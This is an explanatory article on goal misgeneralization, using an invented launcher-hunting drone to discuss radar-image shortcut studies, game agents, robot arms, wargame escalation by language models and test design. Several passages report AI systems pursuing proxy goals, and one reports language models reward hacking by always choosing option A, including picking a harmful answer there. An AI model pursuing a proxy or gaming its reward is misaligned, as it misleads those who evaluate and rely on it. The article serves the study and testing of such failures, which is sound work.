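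Some candidate objectives concern how strikes are scored rather than what is in the scene. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict is right, the agent may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code is correct, and the two differ when the code is too subtle for the engineer to judge. Suppose the air force later retrains the drone on combat strikes that analysts score from video. The list would then need to include "produce footage that analysts will score as a destroyed launcher", which the drone could satisfy by setting a convincing decoy on fire.

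The combat inventory helps shorten the list. If intelligence suggests that crews practise switching off their radars, the second row deserves attention before more unusual ones. But the list can contain only features that someone has thought to name, and radar researchers have worked for decades with a dataset whose telling feature was easy to overlook.

### Radar images in which the ground gave away the vehicle

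Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images of the ground from radar echoes, in any weather and at night. For more than 25 years, the main benchmark for software that recognises vehicles in these images has been MSTAR, a public dataset that Sandia National Laboratory collected in the 1990s. The standard version contains ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the BTR-70 armoured carrier and the ZIL truck. Developers train on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees.

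The test images are new to the software but differ little from the training images. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), the training and test sets show exactly the same vehicles at the same positions in the environment. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) reports that all the images of one vehicle type often share a background. In such cases, the same patch of ground appears with the right answer in both training and testing.

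The scenes are all flat grassland, so a person looking through the images would probably not list the ground as a feature. But Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the vegetation's height, sparseness and water content can all affect how it scatters radar.

Several groups have measured how far networks rely on this clutter, the radar echoes from a vehicle's surroundings. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network that correctly identified 98% of test images, then blacked out parts of them. Accuracy fell to 27% with the vehicle hidden and to 33% with the clutter hidden. From clutter alone, the network identified 23% of the vehicles overall, but 70% of the BTR-70s and 97% of the ZIL trucks.

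Those last two figures need careful interpretation. Belloni and colleagues note that echoes bouncing between a vehicle and the ground can carry information about the vehicle into its surroundings, and that the network may default to "ZIL" when it is uncertain. A partly black image is also unlike any image in the network's training data.

Li and colleagues measured how much clutter, such as grass, contributed to the decisions of eight networks. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. An evaluator who chose by test accuracy would have picked the network with the highest share, which scored 98.2% even though the vehicle itself contributed only 27% to its decisions.

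Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, instead trained new networks on images with parts missing. With the vehicle removed and only a narrow frame of ground left, accuracy was still 73%, against 10% for guessing. With only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings visible, accuracy was 98.5%, against 99.1% for whole images. These figures show how much information each part of the image contains, while the other two studies try to show how much of it an ordinary network uses. Together, the three studies are strong evidence that the background offered a shortcut and that networks used it.

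Shaya traces the discovery of the problem to papers by Schumacher and colleagues in 2004 and 2005. The 2020 survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* lists the background correlation among MSTAR's major flaws but still describes the dataset as the standard benchmark.

The effect of changing the ground is harder to interpret. Shaya reports that MSTAR accuracy fell to 50–60% when Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in the test images. Shaya ran a fuller test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Networks trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes but 22.8% on images from three new, cluttered scenes. Removing the background from both the training and test images raised the score in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the networks.

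That is a gain of 8 points after a drop of 74. The true effect may be larger, because the cut-out square usually included some ground around the vehicle. Even so, most of the loss seems to be a capability failure, in which the networks could not recognise familiar vehicles in unfamiliar places.

A better model did not remove the shortcut. SARATR-X, which its developers pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and Shaya's ordinary network both scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR images. Those scores did not reveal that SARATR-X had extracted more information from the ground. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79%, six points higher than the ordinary network.

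A misleading feature can also come from the sensor's viewing angle. In another of Shaya's experiments, networks trained on images of 30 vehicle types from two angles and ten types from only one. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks correctly identified 9% of images showing the ten types from the missing angle, and assigned almost 90% to one of the 30 types they had seen from that angle. They had identified 22% correctly when no type had training images from that angle. Shaya suggests that the angle itself had become a clue to the answer. If the launcher drone's simulator had shown launchers from above and trucks mostly from the side, "attack vehicles seen from above" would belong on the drone's list of possible objectives.

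Unlike listing features, removing the target can reveal that a system relies on its surroundings before anyone knows which part of them matters.

### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

MSTAR concerns only recognition. A learned policy that chose its own manoeuvres surprised observers in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, concluded in August 2020. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) report in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that eight teams competed. An agent from the company Heron Systems won the final 16 kills to 4, then beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. DeMay and colleagues attribute the agent's success to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks.

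According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agent flew straight at its opponent while firing and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training contests normally may not face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents and is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

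At least two objectives fit the five wins over the pilot: shoot down the opponent, and shoot down the opponent and bring the aircraft home. They call for different actions when a kill would put debris in the aircraft's path. If the simulator left out debris, nothing in training or the contest could have favoured the second objective. The fault would then lie with the simulator and its scoring, so this would not be a clean case of goal misgeneralization. DeMay and colleagues warn that the extra rewards developers sometimes add to speed up learning tend to encourage unintended behaviour.

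The tactic may not have been wrong, either. An air force might gladly trade an uncrewed aircraft for an enemy fighter. Until the commanders specify whether the aircraft is supposed to survive, nobody can say that the head-on attack departed from what they intended.

A second doubt about the agent concerned its skill. It had perfect information about both aircraft, and Aviation Today (2020) cites a weapons school graduate who said this never happens in an actual theatre of war. To win, the agent had to keep its opponent inside a one-degree cone, and noisy sensors could throw off its aim whatever its objective was.

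### Whether a recogniser has an objective at all

A network that matches grass to vehicle names does not seem to pursue anything, and an engineer may prefer to say that it has learned a misleading cue. We can describe the network as having a goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, but that doesn't show that the description is useful.

Most of the analysis still holds without the word "objective". "Attack radar emitters" becomes "treat a radar signal as the mark of a launcher", and the four rules, the two sets and the table do not change. The plainer wording may even help, because it directs attention to the data from which the weapon learned the cue.

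Describing what a system has learned as a "cue" rather than an "objective" leaves out a prediction about what the system will do over time. A cue indicates how a recogniser will label the next image, whereas an objective implies that a drone that finds one radar out of reach will look for another, and will fly around a hill to get to it. Bellot and colleagues defend the language of goals because an observer can make reasonable predictions about an agent in new situations if it behaves as if it has a goal.

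The word "objective" fits some recognisers poorly, because a system has misgeneralized its objective only if it is doing some other task well. A network that has learned which vehicle goes with which patch of grass has no such task in a forest, where it just makes mistakes. Shaya's network comes closer when it sees a vehicle from an unfamiliar angle, since it usually names another vehicle that it has seen from that angle. For a recogniser working alone, "cue" is generally the more accurate word. "Objective" becomes useful when the recogniser's output steers a weapon that can search and manoeuvre, because the same mistaken cue then determines where the weapon goes.

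## What experiments show about objectives under changed conditions

An evaluator with a list of candidate objectives still has to find out which one a drone has learned, and whether anything in combat would reveal it. Researchers have studied both questions in systems that are cheap to train and whose failures do little harm, such as game-playing agents, robot arms and language models. They usually hold some feature fixed in training, change it afterwards, and observe whether the system keeps its skills and what it uses them to do.

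The experiments show fairly clearly what sort of change exposes a wrong objective. They show little about how often systems fail this way rather than through plain incompetence, because the researchers usually picked a change that would produce the failure.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to show goal misgeneralization, using simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels, so it had to learn to run and jump instead of memorising a route. The coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end during training, but could be anywhere within reach during the test.

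"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes an agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere in testing, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles well, but it had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

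An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agent missed a visible coin less often, which suggests that the coin influenced its behavior somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible.

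Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random placement helped further. That is encouraging for the launcher drone, since switching off the radar in one simulated run in 50 would take almost no extra effort. But agents needed more varied training in another game, where a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the mouse kept going there when the cheese was moved. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents improved as the region grew, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

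In a second maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it was then tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the line to get there. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, because the agent had no way to tell from training whether colour or shape mattered.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent picks up keys and uses one to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

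### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates across 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic appeared to have learned to associate reward with the wall at the end of the level.

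The researchers then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it went through and carried on to the right. If it had shared the critic's proxy, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. Anyone who inspects a weapon's network to find its objective could be misled in the same way, because the critic's estimates would have given a clear but wrong prediction of what the agent would do.

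Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong objective from incompetence. They calculate the probability of an agent's path τ in two ways. p_agt(τ) is the average probability across many goals the agent might be pursuing, and p_dev(τ) is the average across fixed rules that react to what is in front of the agent without pursuing a goal. If p_agt is larger, the path looks goal-directed.

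The test used a 20-by-20 grid, with paths generated to imitate each kind of behaviour. Paths to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as paths to the real goal. Paths that wandered at random until they happened on a familiar route had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it has little direct use for a drone.

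### A misleading guide and a game that went on too long

One example from Shah and colleagues is especially useful because nobody designed the agent to fail. Other researchers had trained it to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. The agent gained reward for each correct sphere, lost reward for each wrong one, and could see its past rewards. In training, it often had a partner that knew the right order, and it learned to follow that partner.

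Shah and colleagues replaced the agent's partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still followed it, steering skilfully around obstacles while its score fell far below that of an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The same agent thus pursued the wrong objective after the first change and was incompetent after the second, and its score fell further after the first.

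In another example, Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. Shah and colleagues trained one agent in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable, and then let it play for 200 steps. Late in the longer game, it had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. Training with games of 100 steps solved the problem.

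The agent had changed its own conditions by succeeding, even though the rules of the game stayed the same. An air campaign could change the launcher drone's conditions in the same way. Once most launchers are destroyed or in hiding, a larger share of the remaining radar signals will come from airports and ships. A range trial that ends with the first kill will not test the drone under those conditions.

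### Predicting an objective from the training history

A developer might try to predict a system's objective instead of waiting to see it in the system's behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Twelve of the agents trained on a single object, while the other 96 had a second round of training, usually on a different object. Brown and Young then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, giving it 100 attempts to choose between the two objects in each pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen before.

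The agents' choices were quite consistent, even though nothing in their training determined how they should choose. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairings to give every object a score, much like a chess rating. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.7% of the remaining pairings. The objects were new, but the mazes were as easy to navigate as before, so the change left the agents' skills intact.

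Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the diagonal line. Both groups used convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, so a developer cannot assume that such networks always favour shape or always favour colour.

Agents also continued to value features of their first object after training on a second one. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new. Reversing the training order could significantly change what an agent ultimately pursued.

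Brown and Young built a simple model of this process. It describes an agent by ten numbers, w, and an object by a list of its features, φ. The value of the object to the agent is v = φ · Sw, where S is a table of fitted numbers that reflects how strongly each feature registers and which features the network confuses. When the agent must choose between objects a and b, the model gives the probability of reaching a as:

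exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

The 1 allows for the agent reaching neither. To simulate training, the model adjusts w step by step so that the agent becomes more likely to reach the training object. If all the values start at zero and training on object g runs to completion, the value of another object h, as a share of the value of g, is:

(h · SSᵀg) / (g · SSᵀg)

With the fitted numbers, an agent trained on a red cross should value a black cross about 69% as much as a red one and a red diamond about 29% as much, so it should usually choose the black cross.

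Brown and Young tested the model on 298 agents, 190 of which had trained in mazes containing a distracting object. Given only an agent's training history, the model identified the preferred object 87.7% of the time, or 79.0% when they excluded attempts that reached neither object. A version that used only the last round of training was right 77.3% and 71.7% of the time on the same two measures. The researchers had fitted the model to these agents, but by their main measure of error it did almost as well on agents held out of the fitting.

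If weapons behave similarly, an evaluator needs the whole training history. A launcher drone whose training started from the policy of an older radar-hunting missile might keep some of the missile's objective. But Brown and Young studied one network design and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. They also knew that only colour and shape could distinguish the objects, whereas a drone's evaluator would have to guess which features to put in the model.

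### Robots that followed the camera

Wrong objectives have also appeared in physical robots. Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave one such model, π0, extra training on a robot arm with two cameras. Footage from camera A always came with one instruction, and footage from camera B with another. When the researchers gave camera B's instruction while the model was using camera A, the arm tended to do camera A's task.

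The arm did the right task in only 20% of attempts at these new pairings. The researchers rated its reliance on the camera position at 0.6, where 0 is no reliance. After they added training examples of a third task, filmed from both positions, the score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 75%. The remaining failures seem to have come from a lack of skill at the tasks.

Xing and colleagues created that correlation themselves, but they also found a similar problem in models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of more than a million robot recordings. In simulation, they told three of these models to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection.

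They explain such failures by how the data are divided up. For a dataset made of two halves with no tasks or viewpoints in common, they derive a measure of how closely task and viewpoint are correlated:

4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the halves, measured in bits. If each half has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the correlation is 1, so the viewpoint is enough to identify the task. If each half has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the correlation falls to a third.

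The formula assumes that tasks and viewpoints vary independently within each half. The researchers broke that assumption in simulation by increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten but giving each task its own, and one model's success on new pairings dropped to zero. The drone's range trials had a similar weakness, because the air force varied the terrain and the time of day but never separated the launcher from its radar signal.

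A success rate alone cannot show whether a robot failed because it was incompetent or because it was doing the wrong task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a shortcut rate, the share of attempts in which the robot tries the task that matches the camera view instead of the one it was told to do. Attempts counted in neither rate are failures of some other kind.

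Several models trained on the same data behaved very differently. SmolVLA took no shortcuts, even though it is much smaller than π0. A version of SmolVLA built on Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark results of the vision-language models tested, rarely succeeded and often took shortcuts. General ability was therefore a poor guide to whether a robot would follow its instructions.

Gerigk and colleagues could largely predict the shortcut rate without running the robot. They checked whether the model's internal representation of its next action was closer to the one for the instructed task or the one for the task that matched the camera view. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. The method may be more promising than reading a critic's estimates, but an evaluator must already suspect the camera view to know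 which representations to compare.

### Language models that learned to answer A

Language models can make the same sort of mistake. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large model from DeepMind, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown letters before doing a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?"

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a closer counterpart to CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning to train ten open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice maths questions. The correct answer was always option A, so only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could earn the reward without doing any maths. They then shuffled the answers so that option A was no longer always correct.

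Many of the models had learned to choose option A. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. The two largest Qwen models kept high accuracy after the same training. The model most prone to the shortcut also used it on a question with a harmful option and an honest one. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A and never when it was B.

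The models wrote out their reasoning, which helps to distinguish a wrong objective from lost ability. An AI judge found that one Qwen model chose a wrong answer on 66% of questions even though its reasoning supported the right one. A simpler check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, put the figure at 19%. The model could still do the maths in at least some of these cases, but it is unclear how many because the two checks gave such different results.

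Llama 3.1-8B's results are more ambiguous. It got about 69% of the questions wrong, but its reasoning was right on only 16% to 29% of all questions, so more than half of its errors came with faulty reasoning. It may have lost some ability, or it may have stopped working out answers it no longer needed. An experiment designed to produce a wrong objective can therefore produce faulty reasoning too.

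Another 200 steps of training on shuffled answers brought some models back to normal, while others still favoured answer A. Developers can check for this shortcut by shuffling the answers, but a model that had learned to seek its grader's approval would be harder to detect.

### Which changes expose a wrong objective

In all these experiments, the change that revealed the system's objective broke the correlation between the intended objective and a proxy, but left the system able to act. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a shift "proxy-distinguishing" if situations that separate the two are rare in training but common in use. Other changes only damage the system's skills, as when Langosco and colleagues produced a capability failure in CoinRun by altering the image contrast. The table below compares the two kinds of change.

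| System | Change that breaks a correlation | Change that damages skills |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Coin moves: the agent runs to the end of the level | Contrast changes: the agent plays badly |
| Sphere-visiting agent | Partner misleads: the agent follows it | View flips: the agent gets stuck |
| Launcher drone (invented) | Radar goes off: the drone flies past | Thick smoke: the drone circles |

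Combat can bring both kinds of change at once, and the drone's loss of skill may hide its wrong objective. Suppose the drone has learned to hunt radar signals, and enemy crews switch off their radars in 30% of missions. If jamming and smoke disable the drone in 60% of those missions, it will fly skilfully past a silent launcher in only 12% of all missions. If engineers then make the drone sturdier, so that it is disabled in only 10% of those missions, the figure rises to 27%, because the drone is able to pursue the same wrong objective more often.

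The same may be true of the drones that failed in Ukraine. As engineers fix the drones' video feeds and other faults, any wrong objectives should become easier to see.

Some disruption also affects only part of a system. Jamming may cut a drone's radio link to its operator but leave its camera, navigation and aim working. The drone can then still carry out an attack, but the operator can no longer stop a bad one.

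Wrong objectives may therefore appear mostly outside the fiercest fighting. A new drill for switching off radars, a convincing decoy or an ally that uses the same radar as the enemy would break the correlation the drone had learned while leaving the drone in working order.

### Whether the results carry over to weapons

Sceptics can fairly object that an agent running past a coin in a video game is weak evidence about a weapon. The games are small, and the researchers often removed from training the variety that would have prevented the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to show goal misgeneralization and so provide little information about how likely it is in practice. Weapons developers may also vary their simulations much more than these researchers did.

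A related objection concerns language models that advise on national security. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Panter argues that some warnings about military AI rest on tests that "do not sufficiently approximate real-world, responsibly-deployed use". The main example is a group of studies in which off-the-shelf models escalated simulated crises, often to nuclear war. Panter replies that users can greatly reduce escalation by simply telling a model to be cautious.

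*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested a small model, Mistral-7B, in a simulation. The model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, each with an escalation score. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the score by 48%.

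These results are good evidence that how people use a model can greatly affect its behavior. Testing a model without the instructions it would have in service may exaggerate the danger. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, in an artificial wargame, and there was still some escalation under every setting. They did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored well.

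The remedy also depends on the system responding to its instructions. Xing and colleagues' robot arm had learned to follow the camera position instead, so a more careful instruction might have made little difference. The invented drone takes no written instructions, so using such a weapon responsibly would require other safeguards, such as limits on where it may fly.

CNAS answers the general objection by arguing that misaligned behaviour in contrived scenarios "is still failure" and limits the assurance developers can give about more ordinary scenarios. This is persuasive against the claim that correct rewards and good test scores guarantee the right objective, because one counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee. It is much less useful to a commander who wants to know whether a particular drone will attack the wrong target once in ten missions or once in a million.

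CNAS accepts that critics have reasonably called some experiments unrealistic, and that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in real use. It also acknowledges that there is still little research on military settings. Its example of goal misgeneralization comes from the video game CoinRun, and the military version it describes, a system trained for tactical success that disregards the risk of escalation, is hypothetical.

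The case that weapons could fail in this way is still fairly strong. The same pattern appears in games, language models and a physical robot arm. The sphere-visiting agent and the robots that reached for the can of Coke suggest that it can arise without anyone planning it. The radar-image networks that relied on patches of ground show that military data can contain similar shortcuts.

There is much less reason to expect weapons to fail at the same rates. Placing a few coins at random during training nearly solved the problem in CoinRun, and some robot and language models avoided the shortcut that others learned from the same data. An evaluator would have to test the drone's own policy to find out whether it learned such a shortcut.

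## Designing separating tests and working out what a clean record proves

The most direct way to find out is a separating test, a trial in which the intended objective and a proxy objective call for different actions. For the launcher drone, the simplest is to park a launcher on the range with its radar off. Suppose a drone that hunts radar signals would still hit a silent launcher by luck once in ten trials, while a drone that hunts launchers would almost always hit it. The drone that hunts signals then has a one in 1,000 chance of passing three trials in a row.

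Checking for a proxy can therefore take little effort once an evaluator suspects it. Checking for many proxies at once is harder, and working out how often a drone that has passed might fail in combat is harder still.

### Eleven features in 12 flights

Suppose the evaluator's list of rival objectives involves ten cues, such as a radar signal, a warm engine, a camouflage net and support trucks nearby. Each cue can be present or absent, and so can the launcher. Testing every combination of these eleven features would take 2^11, or 2,048, flights.

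Changing one cue at a time would take only about a dozen flights, but it can fail to reveal that a drone accepts either of two cues. If the drone attacks anything with a radar signal or a warm engine, it will still attack a launcher whose radar is off because the engine is warm, and one whose engine is cold because the radar is on.

A Plackett-Burman design, a type of test plan that two statisticians published in 1946, varies all eleven features at once in 12 flights. The testers put the features in any order and set up the first flight according to this pattern, where + means present and − means absent:

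+ + − + + + − − − + −

For each of the next ten flights, the testers move the last sign to the front. In the twelfth flight, every feature is absent. For any two features, each of the four combinations of present and absent then occurs in three flights. For example, the launcher is present in six flights, three of which also have a radar signal. In the other six flights, the testers can put out a truck instead of a launcher and use a portable emitter whenever the plan calls for a signal.

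A drone that attacks whatever has a radar signal will do the wrong thing in six of the 12 flights, as will a drone that follows any one of the other nine cues instead. A drone that attacks launchers only while they transmit will do the wrong thing in three. For any three features, every combination of present and absent also appears in at least one flight. The flights will therefore expose any consistent rule, other than the intended one, that depends only on the launcher and up to two cues, such as attacking anything with either a signal or a warm engine.

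Twelve flights can't cover all 16 combinations of four features, so a drone that errs only when three cues appear in a particular combination may pass. A drone may also follow its proxy only some of the time. If it follows the radar signal in a fifth of the flights where signal and launcher disagree, it has a 26% chance of passing all six. Flying the whole design twice cuts that to 7%. When a drone does fail, the testers may need extra flights to find out which cue was responsible, because the design partly mixes the effect of one cue with the joint effects of others.

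Some cues cannot vary independently. On the range, the launcher may always have been the strongest emitter in the area, but a silent launcher cannot be the strongest. The testers could put a stronger emitter nearby and treat its presence as the cue instead.

The design would have fitted easily into the air force's original test budget. Repeating it 33 times takes 396 flights, including 99 against silent launchers, 99 against launchers with cold engines, and 99 for each of the other cues on the list.

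### What automated methods can find

Simulators make many more runs possible, and the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends several ways to automate them. In one, automatic domain randomization, a program generates many scenarios by varying the weather, light, terrain, object positions and speeds, sensor noise and the limits of the system's controls. This can reveal whether the system relies on anything the program varies. But testers choose the parameters and their ranges, and the guidebook warns that biases in the randomization can skew the results.

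Boundary testing looks for conditions under which a small change in the input causes a large change in the result. Suppose the simulator can gradually turn down the launcher's radar. A launcher hunter's hit rate might fall a little as it loses a useful clue, whereas a signal hunter's would collapse when its receiver lost the signal. A boundary search could find that collapse even if nobody suspected the radar, as long as radar power was one of the settings it could change. The guidebook suggests using the conditions around such collapses to choose real-world trials, but cautions that the method needs sufficiently representative simulations.

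Automated outlier search flags results that lie far from the rest, for instance by several standard deviations. It could find a rare mistake for a person to examine, but it is less suited to catching a drone that consistently follows a proxy, because if the drone flies past the launcher in a third of all runs, those runs are too common to count as outliers.

In failure-path testing, testers feed the system invalid data, cut its network connection or exhaust its memory, then check that it recovers or fails safely. This mostly finds capability failures. It might expose a wrong objective by accident if testers disabled the drone's radar receiver in flight and the drone stopped attacking launchers that its camera could see. But they could easily record that as a sensor fault. The guidebook proposes addressing such ambiguity with cognitive instrumentation, which logs what a system perceives and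 how it reaches its decisions, but says this may not be enough to make AI components understandable.

### Training where the agent has most to gain

Developers can also use separating situations to prevent a wrong objective. With ordinary domain randomization, they draw training situations from a fixed mix, so rare situations have little influence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares this with a method in which a second program keeps choosing situations where the agent falls furthest short of what is possible. That shortfall is the agent's regret:

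regret = best expected score that any policy could achieve in the situation − the agent's expected score

If a silent launcher stands in plain view, the best possible score is 1 and a drone that hunts signals scores 0, so its regret is 1. If the launcher is in a tunnel that no drone could reach, the best possible score is 0, and so is the regret. Choosing situations with high regret therefore avoids filling the training with hopeless cases, as choosing those with the lowest scores might. The method is called "minimax regret" because it aims to make the agent's largest regret as small as possible.

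The paper proves two results about imperfect training. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and ordinary training stops when the average score is within ε of the best possible. If separating situations make up no more than ε of training, the resulting policy may pursue the proxy whenever the two objectives diverge. For example, if 1% of simulated launchers are silent and training stops within 0.01 of the best average score, it may produce a policy that hunts signals rather than launchers.

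The second result is that a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum will score within ε of the best possible average on any mix of the same situations. The basic version of this theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything about its situation. A drone has only partial information, and the guarantee is weaker for such agents.

The researchers then trained agents in three maze games. Two were versions of the earlier cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests games, and in the third the cheese was usually on a dish. The researchers varied the share of separating mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested the agents on separating mazes.

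With ordinary randomization, agents pursued the wrong objective until separating mazes made up about 10% of training in two of the games and 1% in the other. This result is less encouraging than the CoinRun one, where 2% made a large difference, so switching off the simulated radar in 2% of runs might not be enough for the launcher drone.

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of mazes were separating, while ordinary randomization failed. The best method worked in all three games even when only one maze in 100,000 was separating. It created new mazes by editing ones it had already used, and the researchers gave it the best possible score for each maze. When it had to estimate that score from the agents' past results, it did worse than ordinary randomization in the keys-and-chests game. Developers of a real weapon would usually have to rely on estimates, since nobody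 knows the best possible result in a complicated battle.

The method also needs a way to reach separating situations. When no training maze was separating, the method worked only if its edits could turn an ordinary maze into a separating one. For the drone, the program would need a setting that switches off the radar.

It also needs a correct reward in those situations. Because the drone's simulator rewards even a strike beside a hospital, such a strike produces no regret, so regret would not lead the program to select that situation for training. An evaluator might use the same kind of search to choose tests, but would first have to write a scoring rule that penalised the strike.

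### Cues that nobody named

All these methods vary features that someone has put into a simulator or test plan, so a cue that nobody has named varies only by luck. Suppose that in one trial in 1,000, such a cue appears without the launcher or the launcher appears without the cue. The chance of at least one such trial in 400 is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33%. If the two never appear separately on the range, the chance is zero however many trials the testers fly. Even if the drone fails in a trial that separates them, the testers might dismiss a single failure as a glitch.

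Testers can improve their chances of separating targets from their surroundings by randomizing the layout of the range. If the people who collected the MSTAR radar images had drawn lots to decide which vehicle stood on which patch of ground, and repeated the draw often enough, the ground would no longer have predicted the vehicle, even if nobody had suspected that it could. The same approach works for any feature of the place or time of day, because chance decides which targets appear with it.

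It does not work for features that travel with the launcher, such as its exhaust, its wheel tracks or the whine of its generator. Borrowing launchers from several units and manufacturers would vary some of those. A team that did not build the simulator might also think of cues the original testers missed. These measures improve the odds, but the evaluator still would not know how many cues remain. Sparrow and colleagues consider an efficient search for problem areas one key to testing autonomous systems, but warn that it may not be enough.

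### What 400 clean trials prove

Suppose the drone fails each trial independently with probability q. Its chance of passing N trials in a row is (1 − q)^N. To find the 95% upper bound on q, the evaluator looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)^N = 0.05

If a weapon completes 400 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate, q, is about 0.75%. At any higher failure rate, fewer than one 400-trial test campaign in 20 would produce a clean record. For a large number of trials N, the bound is roughly 3/N.

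Nuclear engineers use this calculation for the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes how the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station underwent 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000. It also lists the conditions that an international safety standard attaches to the calculation, including that the tests must have the same mix of situations as real use, each test must be independent of the others, and testers must be able to detect any failure.

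The drone's trials do not clearly meet any of these conditions. Every radar was on, so the mix may be wrong. The trials may not be independent either. If the air force parked its launcher in only ten places and flew 40 nearly identical trials at each, those 400 trials might provide little more evidence than ten independent ones. The upper bound would then be 26%.

Assessors don't have to assume that test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a method where assessors state how confident they are that successive results are related, and in which direction. The least favourable starting belief that fits those statements is then used to calculate how much confidence a clean record justifies.

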